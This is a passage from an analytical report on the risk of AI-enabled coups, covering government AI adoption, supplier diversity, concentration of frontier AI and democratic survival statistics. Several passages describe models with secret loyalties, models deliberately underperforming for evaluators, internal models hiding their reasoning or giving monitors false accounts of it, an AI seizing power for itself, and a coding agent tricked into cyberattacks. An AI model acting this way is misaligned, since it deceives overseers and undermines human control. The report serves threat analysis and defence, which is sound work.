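Adoption in China is uneven in a different way. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers, publishes its model weights, so a city can run its own copy. In February 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, began using 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek in its offices.

DeepSeek cannot alter or switch off a copy of its model that runs on a city's own servers. But if the weights already contained a secret loyalty, every city that downloaded them would have a model with that loyalty. Local deployment in China can involve many operators running the same few models, while shared platforms in the US offer several models through a few operators. A secret loyalty would be the greater worry with China's local deployment, while misuse by whoever runs the platform would be the greater worry with the American platforms.

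China's Communist Party may reduce the protection that separate operators provide. Officials in two cities can run separate copies of a model and still answer to the same party leadership, which could tell both to change the instructions they give it.

### Which offices matter most

A plotter doesn't need AI in every office, and could leave the agriculture ministry using paper records for years. Police, prosecutors, intelligence services and military headquarters matter much more, because they can arrest opponents or protect them. The offices that pay salaries also matter much more, since soldiers and officials may not stay loyal for long without pay.

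A low average can therefore be misleading. If AI does 90% of the work in five crucial offices and 10% in the other 95, the average across all 100 is only 14%, even though the five crucial offices have little need of people.

The public knows least about AI use in these offices. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their AI uses, and other agencies can leave out those that involve national security. Of the uses agencies did report, 170 at the Justice Department and 86 at Homeland Security support law enforcement, according to Brookings. Together these are only 7% of the federal total, but law enforcement accounts for more than half of Justice's uses and over a third of Homeland Security's. These tools are still far from an automated police force; one kind, for instance, helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

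Uneven adoption also makes oversight harder. Agencies have to explain how they manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. Officials had also moved 32 uses out of the riskier category since 2024, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. If Congress can't tell which offices depend on AI, it may not notice when the important ones no longer need many people.

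### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends using several independent AI suppliers for armies and other critical government systems, so that one compromised supplier could not control them all. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5% chance of having a secret loyalty, independent of the others. With one supplier, a government has a 5% chance that all its AI is compromised. With three, that chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, and the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.7%.

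But the chance that at least one of the three is compromised rises to 14%. Having more suppliers makes a complete takeover of the government's AI less likely and a partial one more likely. This makes a coup harder if the plotter needs most of the state's AI, but easier if a single office would be enough. Each of the most important offices would therefore need AI systems from different suppliers that check one another's work, not just a different supplier from other offices.

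The suppliers' products also have to run on independently developed models. Forty companies selling products built on one model would give almost no protection against a flaw in that model. Having several suppliers also wouldn't restrain a president whose government excluded any that refused its terms, as the Pentagon did when it left Claude off GenAI.mil.

Using several AI suppliers takes longer than using one, because each new supplier requires another round of contracts, testing and security approval. When Pentagon officials launched GenAI.mil with Gemini, they said other companies' models would soon follow, but the next two took almost nine months to arrive. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told the GAO that a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years. Every agency the GAO studied was also short of technical experts, who would have to understand several systems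 instead of one.

Governments have ordinary reasons to pay these costs. Federal guidance tells agencies to guard against "vendor lock-in", in which a customer cannot easily leave a supplier, and a Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid it. This should preserve some variety even if nobody in government worries about coups. However, a department can avoid lock-in while using only one supplier, as long as it could switch to another next year, and protection against a secret loyalty requires several suppliers at the same time.

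### A barrier or a delay?

Uneven adoption will probably only delay the risk of a takeover. Staff in an office without AI can refuse to help a plotter, but that protection ends once AI does their jobs. Adoption can happen quickly. At 11 agencies that the GAO reviewed, the number of generative AI uses rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024. But handing an office's work over to AI takes longer than giving its staff a chatbot, so the delay could still last years. That would give legislators time to set rules for the most important offices.

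Differences in who gives the orders could last much longer. A state police force answers to a governor and a court's staff answer to judges, even if both use the same model as the White House. They would stay independent after automation if they controlled their own AI's instructions and could keep running it after a federal platform cut them off. Neither condition will hold by default, because shared platforms are cheaper and more convenient.

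Uneven adoption across government weakens the case that the United States would be the first country to face a feasible AI-enabled coup. American leaders may get the best models early, but they would have to bring many separate offices under control. Leaders of a small, centralised state that bought one system for its whole government would face fewer such obstacles, even if their models were several months older.

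## Is frontier access spread across too many actors for one to exploit?

Exclusive access to AI is dangerous only while other people's AI is much worse. A sceptic can argue that nobody has such a lead now. Several American companies sell models of similar quality, and Chinese companies publish models that trail them by months. A chief executive who wanted to misuse his company's model would also have to get past staff, customers, the courts and the cloud firms that own the chips it runs on.

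### How close the leading companies are

Public rankings support the sceptic. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. In late November 2026, three different companies held the top three places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of 74 models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, judging by its reported five-point gain over its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The median score was 40.

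Models also rank differently on different tests. In October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Moonshot AI each led at least one of the nine tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as cybersecurity, finance and chip design, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. A plotter's opponents could therefore buy models that were better than his at some jobs. But none of these tests measures persuasion or political strategy, and Kan and colleagues deliberately left government work out of theirs.

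In April 2025, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped a well-known test of hard science questions, and predicted that the number of frontier projects would probably shrink. Judging by the latest rankings, the number has not shrunk yet. The causes Forethought cited, such as rising costs and government centralisation, may need longer to take effect.

Two people who buy the same model may not get the same capability, because users can choose how much computing the model does before it answers. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting, which cost about $1 a task, and 58 at its highest, which cost about $10. That 23-point gap is much larger than the four-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. A government could afford to run a top model at its highest setting on millions of tasks, while a newspaper or a small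 opposition party could not.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer a protection that commercial competition lacks, because nobody can take them back. If a president ordered every American company to cut off an opposition party, the party could keep running a model it had already downloaded. Officials also have less chance to delay these models, since the White House's testing framework does not cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

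How much this helps depends on how good the open-weight models are. Their four-month lag behind the best closed models is an average across many kinds of test. In hacking, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute matched each open-weight model with the earlier closed model most similar to it in hacking skill and counted the months between their releases. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

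The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

In October Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60% relied on private questions or answers. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, probably more because the tests changed than because the models suddenly did. Even 12 points understated the gap, because Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights of the open-weight model in that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points below the leader.

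The British and American test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, shows more clearly what such a gap means in practice. Part of it used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had led open-weight models in hacking a month earlier, reached step 11.

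An attacker who gets halfway into a network may gain nothing, so the practical difference could be larger than the gap between those averages. But even Kimi K3's one complete success in ten attempts matters, because someone running their own copy can keep trying. The result is weak evidence about well-defended government systems, because the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms and had a way in built into it on purpose.

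UK AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The same months could help an insider who has a closed model while opponents have only open-weight ones. Open-weight releases limit how long this advantage lasts, but it could still be large in the meantime.

### Who could resist a company's leader

There is good evidence that staff at the leading companies will speak up. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, some of whom feared that executives would put profit before safety. People willing to tell a reporter this would probably also talk about a plot to seize power, if they knew of one.

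Customers could cancel their contracts, a cloud firm could switch off the chips, and a court could order the company to stop. But they would first have to learn what was happening, most likely from an employee, so these checks are less independent than they look. If AI replaced most of a company's researchers, the cloud firm and the courts might not find out in time. Courts are also slow. Judge Lin took about a month to temporarily block the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, and that dispute was public.

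### The models outsiders cannot use

The rankings also leave out the strongest models. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff are debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models entirely to themselves.

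Google's recent rise shows that public rankings can be misleading. When Artificial Analysis published its revised index on 27 October, Google's best model had 50 points, eight behind the leader. The next day, Artificial Analysis ranked another Google model first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, when only selected users had access to it. Google cannot have made that much progress overnight, so it must already have had the better model while the ranking showed the older one.

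Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. A leader's opponents could therefore buy the top-ranked model but have it refuse work that an approved organisation's version would do.

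*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the most valuable use of a very capable model is to automate the work of the company's own researchers, which helps the leading company extend its lead. A company might then sell less of its best AI, and might never release some systems at all. The paper warns that a company could accumulate power in this way without anyone outside detecting it.

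At least two companies have internal models stronger than their public ones, so the existence of these models does not refute the sceptic. The companies might balance each other with their internal models just as they do with their public ones. But far fewer people would take part in that balance. A court or an opposition party has no internal model, so it would need a rival company to act on its behalf.

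A plotter would also have to trust the model. Mills's sources say the newest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. Someone who relied on such a system might discover too late that it was pursuing its own goals. Everyone else would still be at risk because, as Forethought points out, the coup might succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself.

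### How a small lead could grow

Simple arithmetic shows how much one company's advantage could matter. Suppose there are *n* developers, equal except that one has *m* times as much effective AI labour as each of the others. Effective AI labour means the useful work a company's AI can do, which depends on how many copies it can run and how good each copy is. If each ordinary developer has one unit, the leader has *m* and the others have *n* − 1 between them. The leader's share of the total is:

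m/(m + n − 1)

| Leader's advantage (*m*) | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 83% | 71% | 53% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% | 92% |

With five developers, a tenfold advantage over each rival raises the leader's share of AI labour from 20% to 71%. With more than a fourfold advantage, the leader has more AI labour than its four rivals combined. Adding developers lowers the leader's share considerably when its advantage is modest, but hardly at all when it is a hundredfold.

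Cotra argues that a lead of only a few months could grow into a large advantage if AI sped up its own development. In an invented example, better methods let the same chips do three times as much work each year. A company three months ahead of four otherwise equal rivals would get 3^0.25, about 1.3 times, as much work from its chips as each rival, or 25% of the five companies' total. If everyone's research ran ten times faster and the lead stayed at three months, the advantage would be 3^2.5, about 16 times, and the leader's share would be 80%.

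The three-month lead could shrink if rivals copied the leader's methods or hired away its staff. But Forethought suggests that a company well in front could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them.

Several developers could also work together. Three of five equal companies would have 60% of the AI labour. A company with twice the labour of each of its four rivals would need only one partner to reach half of the total. A government that merged the projects could produce the same concentration without waiting for the companies to agree.

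A 71% share of AI labour does not mean a 71% chance of seizing power, because the formula leaves out soldiers, courts and the public, and treats all AI work as interchangeable. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in one part of the British and American test, and a hundred copies might have done no better there than one.

It also treats each company as if it were one person with one aim. A chief executive could probably divert only some of his company's chips without anyone noticing, while his rivals used most of theirs to serve customers. Suppose the head of one of five equal companies secretly uses 5% of its AI for a plot, and the other four companies each use 1% of theirs to look for plots. Their combined effort equals 4% of one company's AI, so he controls about 56% of the AI used on either side, although his company has only a fifth of the total.

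If the other companies discovered the plot and committed half their AI, they would have two units, while the plotter could have at most one. Several equal companies can therefore protect a country well against a plotter they know about, but much less well against one who keeps his plans secret until he is ready to act.

### The encryption discovery

Companies can be evenly matched while very few people have access to their models' capabilities. On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government.

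This gives the sceptic's view some support. If two companies make the same kind of discovery separately, neither can count on being the only one to have it, so keeping it secret is less useful and fixing the problem is more urgent. The statement points out that American companies are not the only ones doing AI research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

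The two companies may have been less closely matched than the announcement suggests. They say they made the discoveries "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates. If one was three months ahead, it had the knowledge to itself for that time.

As far as the public knows, only some people at the two companies and the officials they informed knew about the weaknesses before the government's warning on 2 December. The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the government coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

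There are good reasons for this secrecy, since publishing the methods could help attackers before other organisations had moved to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. But outsiders would see much the same thing if a few officials wanted to keep such a discovery for their own use. In this case, the people who knew raised the alarm, and both companies plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. A developer years ahead of its competitors could have stayed silent with much less fear that one of them would expose the secret.

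### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

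These evaluators could make it harder to keep a dangerous internal model secret. Rivals and courts cannot respond to a model they do not know exists, and an evaluator who has seen it might tell them. Evaluators could also stay on after AI had replaced much of the research staff.

Bank examiners, however, work for public authorities with legal power over the bank. METR's power comes mainly from what it can see and publish. It is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and a chief executive planning something serious might end the agreement, though ending it abruptly would be a warning sign.

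Six people would also need to know where to look. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules on who may use powerful internal systems and create a team to monitor their use. Forethought wants security measures that bind even senior executives, and wants companies to disclose how they use their compute. If evaluators could inspect those records, they might notice that a chief executive had exempted himself from monitoring or reserved a large number of chips for a private project. Without access to the records, they would depend heavily on staff to tell them.

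Secret loyalties would be harder to find. Forethought warns that a model loyal to an executive could deliberately underperform when outsiders tested it. Evaluators might need a rival's model to detect this, and that model would be good enough only if the leading developers were still close in capability. Resident evaluators therefore work best while competition is strong, which is also when exclusive access is least likely.

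Evaluators who work inside the AI companies offer little protection against a president. Anthropic itself cannot see what the military asks its models to do.

### The price of wider access

Giving more people powerful AI would make it harder for any leader to gain a large advantage, but it would also let small groups do more harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

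Anthropic detected that campaign, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't detect misuse by people running their own copies. UK AISI points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer can never withdraw the model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

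Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used an open-weight model to help defend itself in July when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

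Taking power requires much more than causing damage. Disrupting a city's computer systems would not make the police or the army obey a small group. But the disruption might help plotters who already had troops, or give a leader in office an excuse to claim emergency powers.

Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This would directly reduce exclusive access, but it would also put the most dangerous models on the market. She also proposes training models to obey the law over the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing the models. That would not spread dangerous capabilities. Both proposals need an outside body to check that companies comply. Cotra is less keen on trying to keep several companies at the same level, because a closer race leaves them less time to make their models safe.

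Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent institutions. That could give courts, legislators and auditors the strongest models without giving them to every criminal. But someone would have to choose the institutions, and a president or chief executive with bad intentions would leave out the ones most likely to oppose him.

Wider access would also shorten the head start. If an American developer uses a frontier model internally for three months before releasing it, and foreign governments can download an equally good model four to ten months after that release, the United States would be ahead by only seven to thirteen months. Holding back the strongest models would lengthen that lead and leave more of the plotter's opponents at home without them.

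## Why do rich democracies rarely break down, and would AI change that?

Coups and self-coups have ended dozens of democracies, but nearly all of those were in poor or middle-income countries. If wealth itself protects a democracy, the United States should be one of the countries safest from coups, even if a leader has much better AI than his opponents. But the protection may come from things that usually accompany wealth, such as a government's need for skilled workers and willing soldiers, and AI could remove some of those.

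### The Argentine line

The best-known evidence comes from *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997), which classified the governments of 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships, then compared how long each kind lasted at different levels of income. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person in 1975 was $6,055 in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that income without collapsing, while 39 of the 69 democracies in poorer countries collapsed.

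The risk of collapse fell steadily as income rose. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person had a 12.5% chance of collapsing each year, and could expect to last about eight years. Between $1,001 and $2,000, the yearly chance was 5.7%. By the same measure, Germany's income was roughly $1,500 when Hitler took power, and American income was about $18,000 in 1990. Recessions were especially dangerous for poor democracies, but rich democracies went through a combined 252 years of economic crisis without collapsing.

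Dictatorships did not reliably become democracies as they grew rich. Singapore's income passed Argentina's, for example, but Singapore stayed a dictatorship. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracies begin for many reasons and at many income levels, but last in rich countries. Their finding is relevant to the United States but not to China, which is not a democracy.

Some economists doubt that income is what keeps rich democracies stable. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* argues that once researchers account for lasting differences between countries, high income does not prevent democracies from falling. Perhaps some countries developed good institutions long ago that later made them both rich and stable. If so, a sudden fortune from AI would do little to protect a democracy.

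### What a count of zero can show

A record of no collapses is consistent with some risk. If every rich democracy independently has the same chance, *p*, of collapsing in any year, the chance of seeing no collapse in 736 years is (1 − *p*)^736. If *p* were 1%, that chance would be less than one in a thousand, so a risk that high is hard to believe. If *p* were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no collapse would be 48%.

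Statisticians often look for the highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)^736 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/736 ≈ 0.41%

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. A risk of 0.41% a year adds up to about 8% over twenty years. Across 32 rich democracies, it would mean about one collapse every eight years. An estimate that the United States has a 0.5% yearly chance of an AI-enabled coup is slightly above the 0.41% limit.

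Even so, the limit is too low, because Przeworski and Limongi drew their line at the income of the richest democracy that fell. A line drawn there would have no collapses above it, however high the risk was. Round-number income thresholds are fairer, and Przeworski and Limongi report the counts for several. The table applies the same 5% test to each.

| Income line | Collapses above it | Years of democracy above it | Highest yearly risk that passes the test |
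|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 4 | 960 | 0.95% |
| $5,000 | 2 | 853 | 0.74% |
| $6,000 | 1 | 740 | 0.64% |
| $6,055 | 0 | 736 | 0.41% |
| $7,000 | 0 | 619 | 0.48% |

Moving the line down by just $55 brings Argentina back into the count and raises the limit by half.

The calculation also overstates the evidence by treating each year as a separate test. Many of the 32 countries were American allies during the Cold War, and if the alliance kept them democratic, hundreds of those years reflect the same protection and aren't independent evidence. Above all, nobody had AI that could replace soldiers in any of those years, so the limit applies only to the risk without such AI.

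### Turkey, Thailand and Hungary

Later research found the same broad pattern, but not a perfect record. In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) examined 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimated that a democracy with an income of $5,000 per person has a 60% chance of lasting twenty years, and one with $20,000 has a 97% chance. A 97% chance over twenty years implies a risk of breakdown of about 0.15% a year, well within the limits in the table.

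Turkey is the clearest exception. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used a failed coup in July 2016 to crack down on the opposition, universities and the press. By about 2018 Turkey no longer met the minimum standard for a democracy, although it was 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975, after adjusting for local prices. In constant dollars without that adjustment, it was 23% richer. The Maldives is a smaller and less clear exception.

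Whether Thailand or Hungary counts as a rich democracy that failed depends on definitions. Brownlee and Miao think the Thai army's 2014 coup came close to breaking the pattern. But *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues) treats Thailand as already an autocracy when the episode that includes the coup began, so by its count no democracy fell. The report uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts to rate political systems. V-Dem also classified Hungary under Viktor Orbán as an "electoral autocracy", a country that holds elections but no longer meets the standard for democracy. In 2022 V-Dem was the only major research team to do so. Hungary's income was far above Argentina's line, so a researcher who accepts V-Dem's label would count Hungary as another rich democracy that failed.

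Nord and colleagues also don't count a democracy as having broken down until the country holds an election as an autocracy. Zambia, for example, had become an autocracy again by 2025 but did not yet count as a breakdown. A self-coup early in a president's term might therefore not appear in the statistics for years.

The record is less reassuring if we count coups and takeovers by elected leaders separately. *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014) counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Soldiers caused 55 and elected leaders 27. Once a democracy had survived for about two decades, its yearly risk of a coup fell from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200, but Svolik found no such decline in the risk of a takeover by an elected leader. The age of American democracy is therefore good evidence against a military coup, but weaker evidence against a takeover by an elected leader.

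Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, found that elected leaders caused 39%, 49% or 76% of democratic breakdowns, depending on the dataset. Much of the difference probably comes from the years covered, since the dataset with the 76% figure begins only in 1972 and coups have become rarer. Brownlee and Miao estimate that since 2000 the yearly risk from coups has fallen by 0.9 percentage points, while the risk from leaders in office has risen by 0.6 points.

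### How democratic is the United States now?

Estimates based on income and history put the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States close to zero. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman (2023) called the chance "extremely low". An earlier estimate published by Good Authority put it below 1 in 3,000 for 2016. By the same method, the risk was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972.

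Even with those large multiples, the implied yearly risk was below 3% for Germany and below 7% for Chile just before their democracies fell. A method like this ranks countries well by their background conditions, but it is much worse at identifying a particular leader who is about to destroy a democracy. It also could not detect that he had acquired unusual AI.

Expert ratings of how American institutions work in practice have fallen sharply. V-Dem scores countries from 0 to 1 on an index of liberal democracy, which combines fair elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. The United States dropped from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in its history, and ranked 51st of 179 countries. The index has more than 25,000 yearly scores going back to 1789, and only 36 of them show a larger drop from the year before. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940,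 when Germany invaded.

Most of the damage was to checks on the president. Nord and colleagues report that the score for Congress's ability to constrain him fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the courts' score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. They say the same overall decline took more than four years under Orbán and about a decade under Erdoğan. The United States still counts as a democracy in their data, but no longer as a liberal one. Experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 score relies on the 2024 election. The 2026 ratings will be the first to include November's midterms.

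These numbers are experts' judgements, and the experts could share a bias. V-Dem usually has at least five people rate each item, and its range of uncertainty for the 2025 score, 0.51 to 0.62, is well below the previous year's estimate. That range allows for disagreement among the experts, but it would not reveal an error they all made. When Treisman considered using V-Dem's ratings of political polarisation, he found that they ranked the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide. Pew Research Center lists two other organisations that rate American democracy, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Both publish their own assessments, but Freedom House also relies on experts' views.

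A fall in these scores doesn't mean a breakdown is coming. Brownlee and Miao found 22 countries that backslid between 2000 and 2019 but remained democracies, and only eight breakdowns that followed a measurable slide. *The Value of Tyrannophobia*, a reply to them, objects that they don't distinguish breakdown from backsliding sharply enough, but agrees that erosion is a greater concern than the death of democracy.

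Democratic erosion matters for the risk of AI-enabled coups even if it stops well short of breakdown. A Congress that rarely investigates the president is less likely to find out what AI his staff are using or whose orders it follows. The American decline happened without AI that could replace soldiers, so such AI would arrive in a country whose checks were already weaker than the long record suggests.

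### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea shows how a rich democracy can survive a coup attempt. President Yoon declared martial law on television shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. From 11 p.m., a military decree banned all political activity, including parliament's, and placed the media under military control. But the constitution required the president to lift martial law if a majority of parliament's 300 members asked him to, so the outcome depended on whether at least 151 of them could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers stopped them.

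Police blocked the gates, so some legislators, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fence. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his climb live and asked citizens to come to parliament. Thousands did, and some stood in the way of military vehicles. Special forces arrived by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke windows to get inside. Parliamentary staff piled up furniture to block them and sprayed them with fire extinguishers.

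At about 1 a.m., 190 legislators, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave the building, but Yoon did not announce that he would comply until about 4:30 a.m.

Furniture and fire extinguishers would not have stopped special forces determined to reach the chamber. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, an officer in the command that defends the capital, later told the Constitutional Court that he had been ordered to bring the legislators out, and that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to parliament. The court concluded that parliament had time to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

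Citizens brave enough to confront the troops could slow them down because the soldiers were reluctant to hurt anyone, and each minute of delay gave more legislators time to arrive. Yoon needed people willing to use force on legislators. Machines that obeyed only him might have removed that need, but better AI advice would not have. With such machines, parliament would probably have lost its chance to end the attempt that night, though legislators could still have voted somewhere else, and judges and officials could still have refused to cooperate afterwards.

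Statistics on democratic survival count 2024 in South Korea as a year without a collapse, just like a quiet year in Denmark. V-Dem even recorded a significant improvement in South Korea in 2025. Another weakness of the count of zero collapses is therefore that it doesn't show how close the near misses came.

Brownlee and Miao had estimated that South Korean democracy's chance of lasting twenty years would be 25% lower if the country were as poor as Brazil. If wealth helped protect democracy in Seoul, it did so indirectly, by affecting what legislators, citizens and soldiers wanted and what they expected of one another. Whether wealth would still help with advanced AI depends on which of those effects matter.

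### People with too much to lose

Przeworski and Limongi suggest that fighting for a dictatorship is less worthwhile in a rich country. Suppose two parties of equal size share a nation's income, and one could take everything by force. Its supporters would double their incomes. If they earn $1,000 a year, the extra $1,000 might keep their families from going hungry. If they earn $40,000, the extra $40,000 matters less to them, and the fighting could destroy much that would take years to rebuild. Przeworski later modeled this idea formally in *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), in which democracy lasts in rich countries because "too much is at stake in turning against it".

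This reasoning works for large parties, but much less well for a small group. Consider an invented country of 100 million people who earn an average of $50,000 a year. If 1,000 plotters took just 1% of the national income, each would get $50 million a year. Dictators have always been tempted by prizes like that, but they had to share them with the soldiers and officials who kept them in power. If AI replaced those soldiers and officials, the plotters could keep far more. They might also seize power without a civil war, avoiding the destruction that would otherwise make a coup not worth attempting.

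The lasting economic harm might not deter plotters either. *Democracy in Decline* estimates that countries that lose their democracies become about 1.5% poorer per person on average, and 4–6% poorer after two decades. Losses of that size are serious for a nation but would matter little to plotters who expect to become a thousand times richer.

Ordinary citizens would still have good reasons to defend democracy, and AI could give them more to defend if it made them rich. But their support protects democracy only if they can still make a coup fail.

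### Governments that need workers and taxpayers

Citizens have influence partly because governments need their money and labour. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed people's taxes and military service. Rulers who wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying without being forced.

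AI would weaken this protection only as it replaced workers. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and income and payroll taxes still provide most federal revenue. Suppose taxes on workers bring in $80 of every $100 a government collects. If half the workforce went on strike and stopped paying taxes, the government would lose $40. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and workers paid only $10, the government would lose $5 from the same strike.

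Strikes also have force because strikers know how to do things that nobody else can. Przeworski and Limongi describe an old theory that dictatorships fall as economies become more complex, because employers and officials need the active cooperation of people with specialised knowledge. They found little evidence that this dependence reliably brings down dictatorships. But if it helps protect existing democracies, AI with the same knowledge would remove much of that protection.

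Education may help in other ways. Treisman notes that educated, well-connected people are better at monitoring leaders and resisting attempts to seize power. Przeworski and Limongi found that education made democracies more likely to survive, but that income had a much stronger effect, even after they controlled for education.

AI could help citizens monitor their leaders. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge roughly as much as searching the internet did. It also describes Rosie, software that Brazilian activists built to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

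Governments could also use AI to watch citizens. Page points out that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to monitor some 16 million people. That is one employee or informant for every 57 people, and the Stasi had to pay, persuade or frighten each one into helping. AI could do much of the listening and reading instead. Well-informed citizens would more easily discover that a president was breaking the law, but they would struggle more to organise against him without his knowledge.

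### Soldiers and rival parties

Forethought argues that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal partly because each expects the others to obey the constitution. Such expectations take time to form, which fits well with Svolik's estimate that coup risk falls after about two decades. These expectations would not protect a democracy from a force of machines whose behavior did not depend on them.

However, a developer would not need twenty years to make machines law-abiding, because it could train them to refuse unconstitutional orders before the army used them. But whoever controls the next update could remove that training just as quickly, whereas a president cannot change overnight what a million soldiers expect of one another.

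Brownlee and Miao think rival political parties are a powerful protection against elected leaders who want to stay in power for good. Such a leader has to prevent his opponents from ever winning again, which takes a large coalition, and many of his own supporters may abandon him when they see what he intends. Even fairly poor democracies have this defence. In 2013, Rafael Correa looked likely to become Ecuador's president for life, but by 2017 he had given up running again, and the ally who succeeded him undid much of his work.

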